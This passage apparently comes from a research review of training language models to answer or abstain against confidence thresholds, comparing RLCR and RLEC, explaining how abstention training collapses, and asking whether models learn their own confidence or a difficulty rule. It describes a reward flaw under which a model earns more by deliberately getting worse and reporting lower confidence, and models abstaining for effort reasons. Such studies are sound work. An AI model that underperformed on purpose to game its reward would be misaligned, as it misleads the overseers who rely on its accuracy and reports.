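| 4 billion parameters, all questions pooled | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| 4 billion, average of the eight sets | 0.072 | 0.173 | 0.153 |
| 30 billion, all questions pooled | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| 30 billion, average of the eight sets | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.188 |

The external threshold (RLCR) scored higher at the smaller size, and the trained decision (RLEC) scored higher at the larger. At 30 billion parameters, RLEC's lead in the average over eight test sets comes from SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, two tests of obscure knowledge on which both systems scored below 0. On the other six sets, RLCR averaged 0.275 and RLEC 0.276. RLCR did badly on SimpleQA because it answered with high confidence and was mostly wrong. Recalibration corrects this kind of overconfidence, but none of the baselines was recalibrated. The comparison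 also didn't include P(True) or a learned selector.

He and colleagues also claim that RLEC meets its targets better, using a measure of how far accuracy falls below the threshold. At 4 billion parameters, RLCR's average shortfall was 0.090 on each of GSM8K, MATH, AIME and MMLU-Pro. That is exactly 0.9 divided by the ten thresholds, which would happen if the model never stated 90% or more, so that it answered nothing at t = 0.9, and the measure counted no answers as 0% accuracy. If so, most of this gap in compliance comes from penalising a cautious wrapper for not answering.

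At matched coverage, the two 30-billion-parameter models made similar numbers of errors. RLEC did slightly better on the pooled questions, and RLCR did slightly better on the average across sets. RLEC's clearest practical advantage is finer control. RLCR stated its confidence only in steps of 10 points, so a wrapper had few thresholds to choose from. RLEC's abstention rate on AIME changed smoothly as t moved in steps of 0.01, and it kept rising up to t = 0.95, which was above any value used in training.

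### How training can collapse into always abstaining

The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained at a penalty of 20 is an extreme case of an effect that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically.

Let g be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. Training moves g through a number v, with g = 1/(1 + e^−v), and the push on v for a question is

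g(1 − g) × (expected score from answering).

In the worked example at t = 0.75, answering all 100 questions scores −0.72 per question on average, although 40 of them are worth answering. If each question had its own v, training would raise v for those 40 and lower it for the other 60, and so find the right policy. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns from the 60 partly applies to the 40, and v falls for all of them.

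The factor g(1 − g) then falls from 0.25 when g is 0.5 to about 0.01 when g is 0.01, so the push weakens as the model stops answering, including the push that would make it answer the good questions again. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues show that the penalty's pull on v contains the same factor, so it also weakens when it is needed. Meanwhile, the average score rises from −0.72 towards 0, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement.

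GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled responses. When answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, this division removes the size of that answer's reward and keeps only its sign. Right and wrong answers then affect training equally strongly, so the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, regardless of the penalty the designer chose for wrong answers.

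Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, and it was still near 0 after 8,000 steps, in all three runs. The model's forced answers stayed correct, so it had not lost the knowledge. When they removed only the rewards from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

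The collapse isn't always permanent. A 7-billion-parameter version stayed near 0 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on many of the questions. Similarly, with a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues saw abstention on easy puzzles rise to 97% early in training and then fall back to 10%.

The theory applies only if a model that answers every question loses points on average. Che and colleagues built their mixture to meet that condition, and had the model state its choice to answer or abstain in the first word of its reply. In He and colleagues' work, the training thresholds averaged only about 0.4, and a model that answered every test question scored above 0. This may be part of the reason RLEC did not collapse.

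To fix this, Che and colleagues propose training the confidence instead. The model always answers and reports a probability, and it is rewarded for both accuracy and a good report. The threshold is applied only when people use the system. Because the model always answers, its probability of answering can't shrink, so the training signal doesn't disappear. The accuracy reward has to be large enough, however. Suppose the only reward were 1 − (p − c)², where p is the reported probability and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 40% chance of being right and an honest report would earn 0.76 on average, while one with a 10% chance would earn 0.91. The model could therefore earn more by getting worse at the question and reporting a lower probability. Giving correctness a weight above 1 removes this incentive. The reward used by Wu and colleagues has a weight of exactly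 1, the borderline case, although their accuracy did not suffer.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% with this training, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small classifier read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so these results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

### An existing credence or a rule about difficulty

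If a trained model followed every stated threshold, training might have connected its decision to answer or abstain to a confidence estimate it already had. Or training might have taught it a new rule based on which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

Some models have a usable confidence estimate before any such training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%, with no threshold in the prompt. When the prompt stated a threshold, its decisions depended on both the threshold and its confidence, but it gave its confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have. Training a model like this would mostly need to correct that weight.

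Moon tested whether a model uses something specific to itself by training a control on another model's labels. If it does, training on its own labels should pick out its right answers better than training on another model's. If it only learns which questions are hard, the other model's labels should work nearly as well, because many of the same questions are hard for different models. With OLMo 3, the model's own labels gave no advantage, which is one reason Moon calls what it learned a difficulty prior. With Qwen2.5-7B, they gave an advantage of 0.020 points per question (lower bound 0.011). The same method may therefore have taught OLMo 3 a general rule and given Qwen2.5-7B some access to its own knowledge, though the Qwen result comes from one run.

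Transfer to new subjects suggests that training draws on a signal already in the model. Training on mathematics can't have taught Qwen3-4B which SimpleQA facts it knows, yet it raised the AUROC of the model's confidence on SimpleQA from 0.561 to 0.704 while accuracy stayed at about 6%. Terven and colleagues' selector, trained on TriviaQA, raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.648 to 0.787. General signs of a guess, such as an obscure name in the question, might explain part of both gains. In both cases the ranking transferred but the threshold did not, and each system scored lower on the new questions than it would have by always abstaining.

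Other results suggest that the models learned surface rules. After Moon's fine-tuning, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the two-threshold model's coverage at t = 0.75 from 1% to 93% or more, and the four-threshold model's from 5% to 93%. A request for brevity gives a model no reason to think its answer is more likely to be right. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 of their puzzle models' abstentions, and in 59% the model gave time or effort as the reason ("This is taking too long") rather than doubt about the answer. The model trained at a penalty of 10 abstained most of the time on some puzzles that the unpenalised model always solved. Its training prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if it couldn't finish within a length limit, so it may have learned to give up on long problems, using length as a reasonable proxy for being wrong instead of judging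 how likely its answer was to be right.

RLEC responds to the threshold better than the other training methods it was compared with, but none of those baselines is a policy based on question difficulty or on other models' accuracy. In addition, He and colleagues do not assume that the model has one confidence per question and compares it with each target. The smooth curves are averages over many samples, and an average can rise smoothly while the model's decisions on individual questions switch from abstaining to answering and back. Counting those reversals, as Moon did, and training a copy of the model on another model's record of right and wrong answers would show much more about what the model learned from RLEC than adding points to the curve.
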